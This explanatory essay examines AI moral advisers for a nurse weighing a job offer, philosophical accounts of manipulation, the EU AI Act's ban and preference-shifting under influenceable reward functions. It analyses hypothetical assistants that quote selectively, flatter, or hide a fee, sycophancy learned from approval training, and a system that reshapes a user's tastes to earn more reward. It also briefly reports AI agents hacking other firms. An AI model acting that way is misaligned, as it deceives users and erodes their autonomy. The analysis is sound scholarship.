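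The remaining design is for people who can't take part in the conversation. Most people leave no written instructions about their medical care, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), so relatives often have to decide for them. In many countries they must use *substituted judgement*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) cites a systematic review in which relatives guessed wrong in about a third of cases.

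Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model could predict a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, education and religion, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) recounts. Critics replied that a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values, not those of similar people. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) repeats this objection. Because of it, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose training a language model on material from the individual patient in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024).

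Suppose the nurse's father became too ill to decide whether he wanted a ventilator. Since nobody could ask him, a good guess by the system might have to stand in for his decision. Its accuracy would matter a great deal, because he couldn't correct it if the system had misread a joke he once made about hospitals. The nurse can still decide for herself, so an equally accurate guess about her is only something for her to consider.

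| Design | What it takes as given | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser with entered values | Her values and how much each one counts | Choosing the values, and accepting or rejecting the advice |
| Socratic questioner | Standards of good reasoning | Her values and the decision |
| Personalised model | Her record, and a way of reading values from it | Whether the description is right, and the decision |
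| Patient predictor | His record, and the aim of choosing as he would have | Nothing at the time, though he could have left instructions |

### What each would tell the nurse

The nurse might tell Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser that her father must have good care and that she wants work where she makes the decisions. It could find out which agencies near him have experience of his illness, what they charge, and how often hospitals agree to delay a start date. It might then rank taking the post in six months first, staying second, and leaving at once last. This would be useful, but the ranking depends on how much each value counts, which is what she doesn't know. If she instead enters that an ill parent needs one child nearby, staying comes first.

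Giubilini and Savulescu reply that a surprising answer can help a person towards reflective equilibrium. If someone tells the adviser that he is a utilitarian, and so wants to do as much good as possible, it might answer that he should give half his income to charity. He could settle for a third, or decide that he isn't a utilitarian after all. Similarly, if the adviser ranked staying first, the nurse might be dismayed and learn something from that. But she couldn't tell from her dismay whether she was losing something she valued or only something she badly wanted.

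SocrAI would start from her own tentative answer, perhaps that she should stay because leaving would mean abandoning her father. It might ask whether a daughter who arranges good care and visits at weekends has abandoned anyone, and why she is so sure she would never forgive herself. These questions could keep her from relying on a bad argument, but they could also leave her with two coherent positions and no way to choose, since Lara accepts that several incompatible views may remain after the questioning.

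Lara describes the program as neutral about values because it requires only things like consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts. But he also thinks moral values need a justification that gives everyone's interests equal consideration. The nurse may think she owes her father more than she owes the patients in the new city simply because he is her father. She could perhaps defend this impartially by arguing that everyone benefits if people look after their own parents, but that isn't her reason. According to *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), the original design also assesses whether the user's judgement is ethically plausible, which is hard to do without some view of what is right.

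Only iSAGE would answer the question she asked. It might tell her that she puts family first and would probably stay, since she has spent her Sundays with her father for a year, but that its confidence is low because she has also looked up rents eleven times. This would spare her from rereading a year of conversations and might show her a pattern she had missed. But on Moran's view, a description of her record can't settle what she should care about from now on.

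### What an adviser could add

*Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) describes Flora, who is ordering lunch after her friends have argued about meat and the climate. She may know what she ought to order but choose the roast beef anyway. She may want to protect animals but not know whether fish feel pain. Or the argument may have made her less sure how much animals matter. The paper concentrates on the second case, in which Flora knows her values but not what they require. An adviser is easiest to justify in that case, because a program can check far more facts than she can before she orders.

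The nurse's own values are in doubt, so facts alone won't be enough. But an adviser could still help her remember her past choices. People tend to recall their choices in flattering ways, and Giubilini and colleagues think a written record could correct this. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen suggested in 2015 that an adviser could also warn people when stress or lack of sleep was likely to impair their judgement. The nurse raises her hardest questions on bad nights, and an assistant that suggested returning to them in the morning would help her without knowing anything about her values.

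O'Neill and colleagues add that an adviser can help before a decision arises. Months earlier, when no hospital was waiting for a reply, it could have asked the nurse to think about other people's choices. She could then have worked from some considered judgements that the offer had not influenced.

### Deference and lost skill

Lara objects that an adviser relying on values its user enters leaves the user very little to do. The user picks values, perhaps without much thought, and then accepts or rejects a recommendation without needing to see how it follows from those values. Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their version of such an adviser might encourage deference more than reflection.

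In another of O'Neill and colleagues' examples, Flora's grandmother has lovingly cooked her a chicken. Suppose Flora's values imply that she should eat it, but she eats it only because the adviser told her to. She hasn't understood that accepting the meal would show respect, so her action may have less moral worth, and she will be no better at deciding for herself next time. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that the adviser could easily give her adequate reasons, because its calculations would probably be too complex for anyone to follow.

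This problem is more serious for claims about someone's motives than for reasons for acting, so an adviser can offer reasons more freely. If the assistant tells the nurse that she could leave because her father got on well with a carer last March, she can ask him whether he did and judge whether it matters, however the assistant arrived at the suggestion. If it tells her that guilt is keeping her at home, she has no comparable way to check, and an explanation that doesn't match how the system reached its conclusion could mislead her.

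People seem willing to take moral advice from AI. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), business students and ethics experts, including academics and clergy, found ethical advice from language models as valuable as a human expert's. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports that people often accept AI advice when the stakes are high, although they may consider humans more morally trustworthy. Most of this evidence comes from single encounters in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence about people who have talked to the same assistant for a year.

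Deferring is sometimes reasonable. The nurse would be sensible to trust a specialist about how fast her father's illness will progress. O'Neill and colleagues allow that people may sometimes defer on a moral question too, if they can't resolve it and can reasonably expect someone else to do better. But a friend who gives bad moral advice is accountable for it, and it is unclear how a program could be.

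A person who always defers may also get worse at deciding. Sven Nyholm, quoted in *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026), argues that AI makes it easier to act as if you had a special form of intelligence than to acquire it. Lara's solution is to make the user do the reasoning. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, suggest that advisers should inspire people to act morally rather than merely tell them how to act. Whether either approach would preserve people's skills is an empirical question, as O'Neill and colleagues say of deskilling in general. A habit of taking every family quarrel to the assistant might weaken those skills, though one conversation about a job is unlikely to do much harm.

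### Being held to a record

An adviser that knows someone's past can make it harder for her to change. O'Neill and colleagues worry that a user's values may develop less than if she had thought things through without the adviser, and Giubilini and colleagues mention the risk of self-fulfilling prophecies. If iSAGE tells the nurse that she puts family first, she may stay in order to fit that description. Her choice will then enter the record as further evidence for it.

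Giubilini and colleagues designed iSAGE to track changes in a person's values, but it can detect a change only after it has begun. An assistant would be safer reporting what she wrote, and when, than describing what kind of person she is. "In July you wrote that you would never forgive yourself" leaves open whether she still believes it. But if she had promised her father that she would stay, the assistant could fairly remind her, because a promise should count for something even after a change of mind.

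An accurate record can also be discouraging. In Giubilini and colleagues' example, a committed environmentalist learns that her efforts have fallen well short of her ideals and gives up on the cause. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that people can keep their standards high partly because they are free to fall short of them. If the assistant kept count of the Sundays the nurse missed, she might visit more often, or she might decide that Sundays had never mattered much.

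### Finding a self or making one

Giubilini and colleagues also imagine Alex, who cares deeply about family and loyalty. She calls her parents every week and visits every holiday, until she takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting less often. It points out that her conduct no longer fits her values and suggests video calls. It also tells her that, over the past year, family and loyalty have become less important to her relative to her career.

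These are different conclusions from much the same evidence. If Alex's values haven't changed, she is neglecting something she cares about. If they have, she is acting on her values, although she may not like the person she is becoming. We can't tell from her calendar which is true because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, someone first has to decide which behaviour counts as a lapse.

Some questions about a person's values may not yet have an answer. Giubilini and colleagues associate Taylor with the view that people discover a fairly stable self that already exists, and Frankfurt and Sartre with the view that people create themselves by endorsing some of their desires over others. They favour a compromise, in which the self is stable in the short and medium term but choices and circumstances reshape it over longer periods. If so, iSAGE might be able to report what Alex valued last spring,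 but what she values next spring will depend partly on how she responds to that report.

The compromise is plausible, but it makes the adviser's job harder, because what the adviser tells Alex is one of the circumstances that change her. If iSAGE tells her that she is neglecting her parents, she may call them. If it tells her that her career now matters more to her, she may stop feeling bad about not calling. iSAGE could avoid favouring either description by giving her the dates of her visits and asking what she makes of them. Her answer would probably be part discovery and part decision, so the profile should record it as what she said that day, not as a long-standing fact about her.

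### What researchers have tested

There is little evidence that such advisers help people. Giubilini and colleagues describe their contribution as purely theoretical, and Lara's paper is also a proposal. Rueda told Nautilus in 2023 that nobody had developed SocrAI commercially. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) combines several language models in a working design, but a working design doesn't show that people think better with it.

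People already use AI for private reflection in journaling apps. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these apps and surveyed 20 people who had used at least one. Sixteen wanted to start the reflection themselves always or most of the time. Thirteen disagreed that a journal entry would still reflect their own thoughts if AI rephrased it. Fifteen found it very helpful for AI to expand on their entries, for example with further questions, while ten said the same of summaries and tags. One of the apps, Mindsera, generates summaries of a person's state of mind such as "25% stress and 75% frustration".

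Respondents wanted more structured guidance when they were sad or anxious than when they were happy. People may therefore ask for the most guidance when they are least able to judge it, as with the nurse's bad nights.

The survey measured what users wanted, not whether the apps helped them, and 20 people are too few to represent users in general. Kim and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Zulfikar and colleagues in which AI suggestions based on people's memories improved mental health outcomes. That is a benefit, but people can feel better without learning more about what they value.

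A better test would randomly assign people facing a real decision either to one of these advisers or to writing about the decision on their own. A year later, researchers could ask whether they were glad of their choice and whether they still accepted the reasons they had given, and test how well they handled a new decision without help. Asking only whether they were glad wouldn't be enough because, as Harman pointed out, they might have been just as glad of the alternative.

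### What a good answer would include

Researchers have already found errors in value profiles, so an adviser should show the user the evidence for each claim about her, preferably in her own words and with the date. The man with the cheap kebab, for example, could dismiss the model's inference about wealth because Yun and colleagues had shown him its reasoning.

A fluent explanation can persuade people even when little evidence supports it. Besides showing its evidence, the adviser should give at least one other interpretation that fits and suggest what would help tell them apart. If the nurse has never mentioned a subject, such as religion, the adviser should record her view as unknown instead of giving it a low score, and ask her about it if the subject seems relevant.

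She should also be able to dispute what is in the profile. When Kim and colleagues asked their 20 participants what an app should do after misinterpreting an entry, 11 wanted an easy way to correct it, and six wanted the app to apologise and let them decide whether to update it. Nobody wanted the app to update itself automatically from their tone or keywords. Corrections can be wrong too, since people in the choice blindness experiments accepted false answers as their own, so the adviser should keep her original words beside any correction unless she deletes them.

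If she deletes them, the adviser should also delete any conclusions based on them. This is fairly easy if the profile is made of readable notes that link each conclusion to its source. It is much harder with a system like iSAGE, which learns by adjusting a language model's internal numbers to fit her writing, because no single number holds what it learned from a particular sentence.

An answer that met these requirements might disappoint the nurse. The assistant could show her together her spring remark about other people's plans and her summer remark about never forgiving herself. It could say that her searches for rents might mean she has decided to go, or only that she is trying to picture it. It should admit that much of its information about her comes from bad nights and that she has never told it what her father wants, and it could then ask whether she knows.

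### Who else has a say

Even a careful adviser may serve someone other than its user. O'Neill and colleagues argue that no adviser can be fully personal, because other people build it and make choices that the user never sees, such as how it presents her options. She can stop using it, but she has no good way to check whether it follows her values or someone else's. A company with a commercial or political interest could exploit this, and some ways of doing so would count as manipulation.

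Other people would also like to read the profile. O'Neill and colleagues mention employers, landlords, spouses, divorce lawyers and governments. The nurse's current hospital might want to know that she is thinking of leaving, and the new one might want to know how little extra pay would persuade her. People who never use an adviser are also at risk, because a company with profiles of thousands of nurses could make a reasonable guess about one who never signed up. *Know thyself*, a speculative essay about AI as a mirror for the mind, suggests that such technology could help others manipulate a person but might also help protect her from manipulation.

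Giubilini and colleagues suggest running the model on the user's own device. This would make it easier to keep her profile private, but it wouldn't remove the influence of whoever designed the model. To limit that influence, Lara would give the adviser no human or animal form, forbid it to imitate the user's emotions, and let the user stop at any point to ask where its information came from. These precautions could leave the adviser with less information, because the nurse might not have told a colder assistant as much.

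Consent is a weak safeguard when someone has power over the user. If the new hospital asked to see the nurse's profile as part of her application, she would risk the job by refusing. A rule against employers asking for such profiles would protect her better than the option to withhold consent.

Some developers have published general policies on how their models should treat users' choices. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, said Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. It also said Claude should consider people's long-term wellbeing and whether they would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on Claude. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, said in its 2025 versions that the assistant should not steer users in pursuit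 of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts.

These passages support the nurse's right to decide, but they emphasise different risks. Anthropic's concern with reliance would give an assistant a reason to ask whether she really wants to bring it every hard decision. OpenAI's rule applies more directly to which of her remarks the assistant repeats and which it leaves out. Following either would still require judgement, because even an assistant with no agenda must choose whether to mention the spring remark or the summer one first. Both passages concern how a model behaves towards its user. Whether her employer could obtain the profile depends instead on the company's privacy terms and the law.

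## When influencing someone's values is manipulation

Suppose the nurse talks to her assistant about the job for a month and then makes up her mind. Whether it has manipulated her depends largely on how it influenced her. Consider four versions of the assistant:

- The *open* version tells her that it thinks she should stay, and gives its reasons.
- The *selective* version quotes her own old messages to her, but only those that favour staying.
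- The *flattering* version praises whichever choice she seems to be leaning towards.
- The *paid* version recommends the new job because the company that made it earns a fee if she accepts.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Roughly, manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement while leaving her options open. Rational persuasion gives her reasons and lets her weigh them. Coercion takes away her acceptable options without interfering with her judgement. If the new hospital threatened to ruin her career unless she came, she might correctly judge that she had to go.

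Deception gives someone a false belief. Manipulators often deceive people, but they can also use the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. The selective version of the assistant does something similar when it picks which of the nurse's own messages to quote.

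A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people choose better. Some nudges make information clearer, but others rely on quirks of judgement. For example, a surgeon who thinks a patient should have an operation may say that 90% of patients survive it, because fewer patients would agree to it if she said that 10% die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative.

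Some influence seems innocent even though it is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. People dress up for job interviews, although one smart outfit is little evidence of how they usually look. A graphic warning about smoking can influence a smoker who already knew all the facts. Manipulation therefore can't be defined simply as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion.

### Hidden influence

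Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. They count an influence as covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

The open version isn't manipulative by this definition, because the nurse can see that the assistant is arguing with her. The selective version probably is, because the assistant exploits her inability to remember a year of messages by presenting a few of them as though they were the whole record. She could scroll back and check, but few people would.

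The flattering version praises her choice, and she can't see that it would have praised the opposite choice just as warmly. The paid version hides its fee and exploits the trust she has built over a year of talking to it about rotas and her father's medicines. If it told her about the fee first, it would be more like an estate agent, whose enthusiasm everyone knows how to discount.

This definition works well for most of these cases, but some manipulation is obvious to the person being manipulated. If the open version asked the nurse every evening how she could live with herself, she would know what it was doing, and most people would still call it manipulative. Nagging and peer pressure are similar. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept that more covert influence is usually more manipulative, but warn that covertness can be a misleading measure of manipulation.

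Susser and colleagues also argue that manipulation damages autonomy, roughly a person's ability to live by her own decisions. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology has this effect. This seems right, since a company can try to manipulate its users and fail.

### Making someone fall short

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed an account of manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers it the most significant recent attempt to clarify the idea. On Noggle's account, a person's beliefs should ideally be true, her emotions should suit the situation, and she should pay most attention to what matters most. To manipulate her is to try to make her fall short of these ideals, as the influencer understands them. For example, Shakespeare's Iago manipulates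 Othello by making him jealous when Iago knows there is nothing to be jealous of.

Whether influence is manipulation depends on the influencer's own standards, so two people could say the same thing to the nurse and only one of them would be manipulating her. An aunt who tells her she should feel guilty about leaving, and believes it, is only giving an opinion. A manager who tells her the same thing to avoid replacing her, but thinks guilt would be absurd, is manipulating her.

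This gives sensible results for people but is hard to apply to the assistant. The selective version is manipulative only if it regards the missing messages as important. If it has concluded that her complaint about other people's plans was just tiredness, leaving it out is an honest mistake. The flattering version may have no view about what she ought to feel, and so no standard for her to fall short of. The company's standards could replace the assistant's, but the company may never have thought about the nurse's problem.

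Noggle's original account also does not easily explain pressure, since someone who gives in to nagging may have no false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. In 2025 he proposed a broader account, in which manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. He thinks successful nagging gets someone to act against their own better judgement, which counts as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question whether this explanation will convince people.

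### Four features of an AI system's influence

Carroll and colleagues wanted an account that researchers could apply to AI systems. They do not settle on a single definition, but describe four features that a definition might include:

- *Incentive:* influencing the person would increase the reward that the system receives during training.
- *Intent:* researchers can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
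- *Covertness:* the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm:* the influence leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

They think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it and doesn't agree. But the nurse could know about the nightly questions, hate them, and still be free to take the job. That is pressure, but it doesn't seem to be coercion.

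The other three features are useful because one can be present without another. A system may have an incentive to influence people but never act on it, perhaps because it had too little training. It may also do something manipulative once, by chance, while trying out different behaviours. And influence can be covert without doing harm, or at least obvious harm.

| Version | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Falling short of the influencer's standards | Incentive, intent, covertness and harm |
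|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Not manipulative | Not manipulative if it believes its own reasons | Not covert, so probably persuasion |
| Selective | Manipulative if she couldn't easily notice what is missing | Manipulative only if it thinks the missing messages matter | Covert, but its incentive and intent depend on why it selects |
| Flattering | Probably manipulative | Unclear, because it may have no standards for her | Clear incentive if users' approval trained it, but doubtful intent |
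| Paid | Manipulative if it hides the fee | Manipulative only if it thinks the job is worse than it says | Covert, with a clear incentive if the company trained it to increase fees |

The accounts agree on the open version and differ most on the flattering one, which is probably the most realistic. Researchers call an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user *sycophancy*.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

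An AI system can learn manipulative behaviour without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a language model could do this. It may imitate the human writing it learns from, which includes plenty of manipulation. Developers also commonly train models on people's approval of their answers, which rewards anything that wins approval, including flattery and unjustified confidence.

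One response is to define intent in a way that doesn't require a human mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by one of them, Hal Ashton, based on criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The flattering version could have criticised the nurse's plan. During training, it received a signal when people approved, and their approval raised its reward. It is harder to tell whether it foresees that praise will please her. Researchers would have to examine how the model represents her, which they can't yet do reliably.

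Another test uses only the model's behaviour. Researchers could change the training so that praise no longer earned approval, and see whether the flattery disappeared. If it did, the flattery was probably there because of its effect on people. That would be good evidence of an incentive, but it wouldn't show that the model plans anything when it talks to the nurse.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other places to look for intent, such as the designers, the product's purpose and the user. It also suggests judging by what someone could have foreseen, as negligence law does. The philosopher Michael Klenk similarly thinks that manipulation in general means influencing someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them.

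Klenk's view fits the flattering version better than the other accounts do. That version praises the nurse's choice whether or not she has good reason to make it, and a company that trained it on approval without checking for this has been careless. The view may cover too much, since a friend who repeats a comforting proverb without thinking would also count as a manipulator. But a higher standard of care seems fair for a company whose product advises millions of people. Investigators can also look for carelessness by checking whether the company tested for flattery.

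### No untouched baseline

To say that an assistant changed the nurse's values for the worse, we need to know what to compare them with. Carroll and colleagues reject the obvious choice, the values she had before she began using the assistant, because people change anyway and many changes are good. When a person learns something from the news, her beliefs change, but nobody has wronged her.

A better comparison is with how she would have changed without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues call these changes *natural shifts*, and some researchers have tried to estimate them for systems that recommend posts or videos. But it isn't clear what "without the system" means. For a social media feed, it could mean posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed or no feed. Without the assistant, the nurse might have talked to her sister, who emigrated, or to an aunt who thinks daughters should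 stay. Each would have influenced her, and neither conversation is more natural than the other.

Natural shifts in values may also be bad. Left alone with her tiredness, the nurse might have become bitter about her father. An assistant that prevented this would have influenced her values, and she would probably be grateful.

At the other extreme, some researchers propose counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that this definition would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn more. They add that people can agree to be influenced, for example by asking a recommender to get them more interested in maths. The nurse might similarly ask the assistant to help her become more patient with her father.

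Some influence is inevitable, but that doesn't justify a company in choosing whichever kind it likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded train. The passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, the assistant has to quote some message first, but that doesn't entitle its maker to choose the order that earns a fee.

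This reply shows that deliberate influence needs its own justification, but it doesn't supply a baseline. The train example has one, because the rival would have stayed on the train, whereas the nurse may have had no settled view for anyone to push her away from.

It may be better to ask what the assistant's advice depends on than where her values would have ended up. The philosopher Moti Gorin suggests that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Suppose her father said he would hate her to turn down the job for his sake. A good adviser would take this into account. The selective version of the assistant would leave it out, the flattering version would mention it only if she already wanted to go, and the paid version would recommend the job regardless. If the open version kept arguing for staying exactly as before, that would be a reason to suspect it too.

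Developers could run this test by changing one fact at a time and comparing the assistant's answers, without estimating what anyone's values would otherwise have been. They would still have to decide what counts as a reason, and for the nurse that depends partly on the values she is trying to form. But she has reason to care about her father's wishes and how well he is looked after, whether she thinks he needs one of his children nearby or just good care.

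### Endorsement as a test

An alternative is to let the nurse decide. *Endorsement* is a person's approval, on reflection, of a value or of a change in her values. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users after a change whether they approve of it. This would base the judgement on what users say they want, though the researchers accept that it wouldn't avoid value judgements altogether.

A successfully manipulated person endorses the result. If the selective version convinces the nurse that she has always put her father first, she will judge the change by the values it gave her, and approve. She may also fail to notice any change, like the students in Bem and McConnell's study. Her disapproval would still be good evidence that something was wrong, but her approval would be much weaker evidence that nothing was.

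#### Approval by the earlier self

Someone could ask the nurse before the conversations start. Carroll and colleagues mention a version of this for social media, in which a company would ask people how much time they want to spend on its site next month and then take the answer into account. Asking in advance helps because the influence in question can't have shaped the answer.

But requiring a person's approval in advance gives too much weight to her earlier values. Someone brought up to despise another religion might wrongly refuse to become more tolerant. People also can't approve in advance of a value they don't yet understand, which is why Paul's cases of new parents are hard.

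Advance approval works better for methods than for results. In June, the nurse can say that she wants to see messages on both sides and to know who pays for the advice, even though she can't say what she should value in September. The selective and paid versions would then break an agreement, whether or not she later agreed with their conclusions.

#### Approval with full knowledge

The nurse could instead judge the change once she knows how it came about. She would learn that the assistant had found eleven relevant messages and shown her only the six that favoured staying. If she then wanted to read the other five before deciding, her earlier endorsement was worth little.

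This is a clear improvement, and it easily exposes the selective and paid versions. It works less well when the influence has also changed her view of the method. If the assistant has convinced her that any thought of leaving is a temptation, she may be glad that it hid the other five messages. Carroll and colleagues add that even the designers of these systems don't fully understand the systems' behavior, so perhaps nobody can tell her everything that influenced her.

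#### Christman's condition

In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it arose. Roughly, it is her own if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had been paying attention. Her reflection must also be free of self-deception and anything else that stops her from thinking properly. In later work he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on its history.

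If the nurse had watched the selective version choosing her messages, she would presumably have stopped it, and she would probably have objected to the fee too. Her objection to the flattering version is less certain, because some people enjoy praise even when they know it is automatic. The condition also keeps ordinary influences from counting as manipulation. Her love of nursing may have begun because a teacher she admired recommended it, and she might not have minded that even if she had noticed it at the time.

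Christman's requirement about reflection covers the person who has learned to welcome the hidden messages. If the assistant made her afraid to consider leaving, her approval doesn't count, because fear prevented her from thinking properly. But someone has to decide which influences prevent proper thought and which teach it. Her upbringing shaped her ability to reflect long before the assistant did, and anyone who tries to judge such influences has been shaped by them too. People can also be wrong to resist an influence. A man in treatment for a drinking problem might resist every step and still have good reason to value being sober.

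Christman's condition seems the best of these repairs because it concerns how the value arose and still leaves the judgement with the person. It is hard to apply, though, because it depends on what she would have done if she had noticed something she didn't. An assistant could make this less hypothetical by showing her how it chose its evidence while she is still deciding, and by letting her ask someone else about it.

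### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a), in the EU AI Act's *Chapter II*, bans some AI manipulation outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, and a system breaks it only if it meets all of them:

1. **Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.** The ban covers the companies that develop an AI system and the organisations that use one, but not people using it purely for themselves.
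2. **The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.** Subliminal techniques work without the person's awareness. Purposefully manipulative ones aim to influence her in a way that undermines her free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. Deceptive ones present false or misleading information.
3. **The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour.** It must do this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
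4. **The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.** The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can affect someone other than the user.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from there to the harm.

The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission says it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's feedback, and cites Carroll and colleagues. The Commission makes an exception for incidental behaviour if the company took suitable precautions against reasonably likely significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers added the word "effect" during drafting so that the ban would also cover unintended distortion.

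The ban can also apply when people know that a system is trying to influence them but can't resist it, so it could in principle cover the nightly questions about how the nurse can live with herself.

The third condition brings back the baseline problem, because it refers to what the person would otherwise have decided. The Commission addresses this by asking whether the technique would probably impair the decisions of an average person in the group it targets. If the manipulation is highly personal, investigators may consider its effect on a particular individual instead. They don't need to prove that anyone's behaviour has already changed.

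### Applying the ban to the four assistants

If the nurse lived in the EU, the open version would almost certainly be legal. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, in which the persuader is transparent about their aims, gives accurate information and lets the person evaluate it. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason.

The selective version probably uses a prohibited kind of technique. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, where a system draws attention to some content so that people don't notice the rest. The Commission also cites a consumer law ruling that accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decisions. But the nurse is unlikely to suffer what would count as significant harm by staying in her present job. She would lose some pay and a promotion, though she could apply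 for another post later.

The flattering version might meet the second and third conditions, since it could have learned to exploit her wish for approval. Whether it met the fourth would depend on what it praised. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists chatbots that encourage self-harm as an example, and a flattering assistant might do this if it agreed with a user in despair. Praising a sensible nurse for either of two reasonable choices is far less harmful.

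The paid version is the most likely of the four to break the ban, but only if the job would be ruinous for her, for instance because she would have to sell her home for a post that the hospital was about to cut. The Commission treats secretly using people's emotions to sell them things at higher prices as manipulation, but the ban would apply only if the harm was significant. Ordinary consumer law would probably help her more against a hidden fee, because it protects people from misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm.

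The ban therefore covers much less than any of the philosophical accounts. The Commission says it should be interpreted narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is reasonable for a ban, but it means an assistant could manipulate the nurse into a moderately bad decision without breaking it. The ban also barely addresses values as such. A system could change what she cares about for years, and whether it broke the law would depend only on what she did as a result and who was harmed.

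The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

### Enforcement so far

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels* reports that the EU's AI Office and national authorities gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026. On the same day, chatbots had to start telling people that they are talking to a machine, which wouldn't help the nurse, who already knows. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, there is now a tool for reporting suspected breaches.

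The first major test of these powers concerns hacking rather than manipulation. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case in its headline as the first such test. The Commission opened an earlier investigation into X's chatbot, Grok, over sexualised images, but did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes. By mid-October 2026, there appears to have been no public case under the ban on manipulation, so it remains unclear how much an assistant would have to distort a decision like the nurse's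 to break the law.

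## How an AI that models preferences can change them

An assistant can change the nurse's preferences without anyone intending it. If a company trains the assistant to satisfy her, the assistant may score better by making her easier to satisfy. If the assistant tells her what she is like, she may come to fit the description, even if its training doesn't reward influencing her.

### Tastes that the system can alter

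Developers commonly train an AI system to maximise a reward function that represents the user's preferences, and they usually assume that these preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model has five parts:

- *s* is the state of the world.
- *θ* is the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges what the system does.
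- *a* is the system's action.
- The *transition function* gives the probability of each next *s* and next *θ*, given the present ones and the action.
- *R* with the subscript *θ* is the reward function of a person in that cognitive state. Each cognitive state has its own.

A single action can therefore change both what happens to a person and how she will judge what happens next.

In an invented example, the nurse lets her assistant choose her weekend reading for ten weeks. She likes essays about nature, and a week of them is worth 1 to her. The assistant could instead spend the first week coaxing her to follow celebrity feuds. That week would be worth 0, but she would come to love the feuds, and each of the other nine weeks would be worth 3. By her original taste, a week of feuds is worth −1.

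| | Week 1 | Weeks 2 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her present taste | 1 | 9 × 1 | 10 |
| Shift her taste, judged by her taste at the time | 0 | 9 × 3 | 27 |
| Shift her taste, judged by her original taste | 0 | 9 × −1 | −9 |

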